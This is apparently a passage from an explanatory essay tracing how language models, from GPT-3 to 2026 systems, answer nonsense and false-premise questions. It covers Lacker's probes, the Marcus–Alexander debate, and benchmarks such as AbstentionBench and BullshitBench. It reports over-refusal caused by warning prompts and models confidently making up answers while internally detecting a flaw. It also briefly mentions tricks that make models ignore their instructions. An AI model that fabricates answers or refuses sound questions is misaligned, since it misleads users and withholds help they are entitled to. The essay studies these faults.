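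GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but have answers. It replied that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. It did distinguish between being asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother ("I don't know") and the name of his pet lobster ("Yo be real"). Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

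Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers where it had answered "I don't know" under Davis's own prompt. This supports part of the case for better prompts, since the option to answer "I don't know" had stopped GPT-3 from making things up. However, with that option it also declined many easy questions.

Other attempts in the LessWrong thread had equally mixed results. When one commenter used rictic's instruction, GPT-3 called a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents nonsense. Another reran the questions with a setting that generates twenty answers and keeps the most probable one. GPT-3 then gave the sensible answer that there was no record of Galileo visiting San Marino, but it rejected the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly before. Its last five answers all began "There is no record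 of", so a good answer can also turn into a stock phrase. In a further run with a "don't know" option, someone asked whether common law measures judicial precedents in feet or in metres, and GPT-3 gave a sensible reply rather than a stock refusal, answering that they "are not measured in feet or in meters".

### How much the warning gives away

One commenter in the thread objected that telling GPT-3 to expect nonsense makes the task far easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. Suppose GPT-3 initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a question being nonsense, and objects only when that probability reaches 80%. The evidence in the question must then raise the odds of nonsense from 1:9,999 to 4:1, a factor of about 40,000. If the warning raises the initial probability to one in three, the odds start at 1:2 and the evidence needs to raise them only by a factor of 8.

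Simple clues could supply evidence of 8 to 1 that a question was nonsense. For example, the words "transport" and "Egypt" seldom occur together in sensible sentences about bridges. The commenter expected that a programmer with a few hundred such tricks could do quite well on an even mixture of sense and nonsense, but if nearly every question were sensible, would struggle to beat a program that always guessed "sensible". The numbers were only illustrative, but one in three is about right for Sabeti's prompt, where more than a third of the printed examples were nonsense.

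The same calculation also weakens the sceptics' use of Lacker's transcript. If GPT-3 had picked up evidence of 1,000 to 1 that the question about grass was nonsense, it would still have been only about 9% confident that it was, and would have gone on answering. Lacker's questions can't distinguish such a model from one that detected nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that GPT-3 would object once it was confident enough, but Lacker's prompt gave it little reason to.

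When nonsense is rare, a warning can also make the model reject many good questions for each nonsensical one it catches. Sabeti's prompt wrongly rejected 2 of 26 sensible questions, not counting the unknowable ones. At that rate, someone who asked 10,000 questions, one of them nonsense, would have nearly 770 good questions rejected. This figure is rough because Sabeti chose his questions by hand, but the problem is real for anyone building a product. According to a commenter in the thread, OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt had adopted a similar device by 2022, with "Unknown" in place of "yo be real".

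GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense when it was warned, so sceptics can no longer treat the eye on a blade of grass as proof that it could not. They can still point out that a person needs no warning, and that the bulldozer in the breadbox was a mistake about a meaningful question. Those who blamed the prompt showed that GPT-3 had an ability Lacker's questions had missed, but they did not show whether it came from understanding feet and eyes or from noticing which words rarely go together. Questions that are meaningful but oddly worded test this better, and GPT-3 did poorly on the ones Davis tried.

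## What later tests show

In June 2022 Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six stories that Marcus and Davis had published as failures two years earlier. He reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the new completions, the drinker took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste of cranberry juice, the dinner host took the legs off the table, and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander counted four clear successes. He gave half a mark for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit to court, though GPT-3 added that this would not normally be suitable. He gave no credit for a story about buying Jack a top because, in GPT-3's version, a character says that he "will like a bottom".

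Alexander had got similar results with the questions Marcus used against GPT-2, and he expected new models to keep fixing most of the failures Marcus found in earlier ones. He didn't think this proved the models understood anything, because someone could also fix a particular flaw in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, without making it intelligent. But he thought none of Marcus's examples had identified a permanent limit.

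Davis and Marcus objected that rerunning only old failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They tested the newer model on 80 examples, nearly their whole 2020 set, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error on 80 examples is about eleven points either way. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 its answer was five.

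Alexander's method also exaggerates improvement when answers are partly random. A model that got each story right half the time would get at least four of six right in about one attempt in three, and the old GPT-3 had already passed two of these six at temperature 0. But the totals don't show how much milder the mistakes had become. The new model said that the drink with grape juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, and Davis and Marcus marked this as flawed. Its answer about eating soup without a spoon suggested asking the waiter for one, but they failed it for mentioning a fork as a fallback. They agreed that the newer version was much less likely to give "risibly bizarre answers".

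In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that the models were improving but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they had more data about how people use words but still no model of the world. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so his published examples might have been in it. Alexander had tried to rule this out for the GPT-2 questions by also asking similar ones of his own. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

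Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. In his second post on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that Marcus couldn't name any kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, and nobody concludes from a score like the child's that a child lacks some essential faculty.

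Examples can't easily refute either man's position, because Marcus can always point to a new failure and Alexander can always wait for the next model. A better test is whether failures on easy questions become rare. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reported on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so it still gets some easy questions wrong, but this is a much smaller complaint than the one Marcus and Davis started with.

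### Models trained to answer

Part of the change between 2020 and 2022 came from a new kind of training. OpenAI had people write good answers to users' requests and rank the model's own attempts, then trained GPT-3 on both. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered questions without first seeing a page of examples, so Lacker's default prompt was no longer necessary. But it still tended to accept false premises in questions, such as one asking why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported this fault in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that described the method.

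When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it said the model could "challenge incorrect premises". Its announcement compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT on a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. The request has the same kind of false premise as Lacker's question about the president in 1600, and ChatGPT objected without being warned. However, this was a single example chosen by OpenAI.

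### From probes to benchmarks

Researchers tested models on unanswerable questions before Lacker's post. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) traces the approach to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test. The system gets a paragraph and a question, and must either find the answer in the paragraph or report that it isn't there. Developers trained their systems to decline by using thousands of such unanswerable questions. Few tests before 2020 checked whether a general-purpose model would reject a bad question without any hint that it could.

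A benchmark has fixed questions and a scoring rule, so researchers can compare models and nobody can drop the questions a model handles well. A good one also includes sensible questions as controls, since a model could otherwise get full marks by rejecting every question. But Lacker's informal probe was quicker to produce, and he published it less than a month after OpenAI opened its beta. GPT-3 also could not have seen the answers, because he had just made up the questions. Once questions are public, later models may train on them.

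*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) begins with "How many eyes does the sun have?", a question Lacker had asked in the same words. Its benchmark, FalseQA, pairs questions that have false premises with sensible versions. Hu and colleagues found that models often already had the knowledge to object, and that training on a few hundred examples was enough to get them to use it. It isn't always clear which questions are nonsense, though. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), which used 687 questions of each kind from FalseQA, found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" in both groups.

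Other benchmarks covered related problems. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asks 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common myths. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the myths better. The "known unknowns" task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, mixes questions that have known answers with questions nobody can answer. CREPE (2023) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false assumption, so such questions are common in ordinary use, even if few people ask how many eyes a blade of grass has, as Lacker did.

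### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, FalseQA and the known unknowns, and tests 20 models on them. The collection has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or unknown answers, and others leave out a fact the answer depends on, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. A model counts as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, points out the problem or asks for the missing information. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Another language model marks the responses, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

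Scores varied widely between datasets. Some models were almost perfect on the known unknowns, while recall fell close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average, which counts against the idea that scale alone would solve the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at how training affected abstention, using Tülu 3, a family of models whose makers released a copy after each stage. Learning from example answers, and then from pairs of better and worse answers, improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention got worse on questions that left out necessary information. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics, then reduced abstention.

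Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse still. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Given a maths problem with a number missing, they often invented the number. Their written reasoning sometimes contained doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. When one of these models was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on questions that had answers, but its ability to spot questions that didn't stayed the same or got worse.

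An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more wrongful refusals. That is a better result than Sabeti got from "yo be real" in 2020. But 44.7% of the questions that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sampled from the benchmark were unanswerable, a far higher share than in normal use, so the harm from wrongful refusals is easy to miss.

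### Nonsense that sounds expert

The closest successor to Lacker's post is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics, according to Gostev's page for *BullshitBench v2* (2026). The questions combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense, or refer to plausible-sounding methods that don't exist. This makes them harder than "How do you sporgle a morgle?", where the strange words are a clue. Three language models from different companies grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge, or acceptance of the nonsense.

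In 2026, Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Gostev added GPT-5.5 in May. The table gives the share of responses that clearly pushed back.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
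| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

GPT-5.5 chat partly challenged another 39 questions and accepted the remaining 27. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Larger models did somewhat better, unlike in AbstentionBench, but DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) did far worse than Qwen 3.5 (397 billion). More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it hurt. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to spot nonsense, and that this ability doesn't come automatically with size.

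BullshitBench has no sensible control questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Its score also depends on how a model replies as well as what it notices. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* found that in about 6% of the replies graded as accepting the nonsense, the text showed that the model had noticed it but tried to help anyway.

The gap between companies nearly disappears on *Quantum-Audit* (2026), which includes 350 questions about quantum computing that contain a false premise. One such premise is that Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers, solves every problem in a famously hard class. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 65.7% of the premises and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%, a difference of three questions. Both scored around 80% on ordinary open-ended questions about the subject. Some of Claude's lead on BullshitBench may therefore come from a greater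 readiness to object, though *Quantum-Audit* also requires more specialist knowledge.

Small models can do much worse on false-premise questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one that runs on the user's device, and it made up answers to 69.1% of the 110 it was asked. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sensible questions, so its refusals were not random. A comparable Llama model made up answers to about 13% of the same false-premise questions.

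*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist and found that their behaviour on these predicts how they handle real but rare ones. If that holds generally, a model that confidently answers Lacker's question "How many bonks are in a quoit?" is also likely to make things up about obscure subjects, where the user is less likely to notice.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, put much of the blame on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing always pays. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess is now worth

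*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such a penalty in their instructions.

This fits the results from AbstentionBench, where training that rewarded correct answers made models less willing to abstain. Such training doesn't explain Lacker's transcript, because the GPT-3 he used hadn't received it and was only continuing a page of confident answers.

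In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that a group of internal features pushes the model towards declining to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress that push and it answers. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the push, and the model says it doesn't know who that is. When the researchers switched on the features for known names, the model invented facts about Batkin. The same error can occur without intervention when a model recognises a name but knows little about the person.

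If questions work the same way as names, "morgle" should be easier to reject than a blade of grass with eyes, because grass and eyes are both familiar. The researchers did not test this. Declining to answer may also not be closely tied to noticing a problem. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened an internal signal for abstention and raised the abstention rate to between 88% and 98% on three sets of questions that called for it. But the change also made models abstain in small talk. A Llama model greeted with "Hey man, what's up?" replied that there was no previous conversation or context.

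Several studies suggest that models often detect a problem without mentioning it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they went on to answer both. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the model Minerva-7B on 125 prompts containing a falsehood. The model repeated the falsehood in 29 cases, and in 25 of those the researchers could read the correct answer from its internal activity. Phrasing mattered a great deal. One way of introducing the falsehood led to 18 errors in 25 prompts, while another led to only 3 in 25. These results are the best support so far for the view that a model can give an absurd answer without lacking the relevant knowledge.

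The evidence is weaker for real questions, where the mistakes are subtler. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether five models were less confident when answering the CREPE questions that had false assumptions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, raw confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58. On another benchmark, SelfAware, the researchers could separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but much of that success came because the two groups differed in subject and vocabulary. Davis had a similar worry about "yo be real".

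### Strange questions in a real Turing test

Lacker had advised judges in a Turing test to ask some nonsense questions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives some idea of how well that works. Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%.

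The prompt mattered here too. Both successful models had instructions to play a particular kind of young person. With only a minimal instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%.

Most judges made small talk or asked about the other party's life and opinions. The most accurate judges were those who said something strange or tried tricks known to make language models ignore their instructions. This only partly supports Lacker's advice. The judges chose their own tactics, so those who thought to say something odd may have been better at spotting machines anyway.
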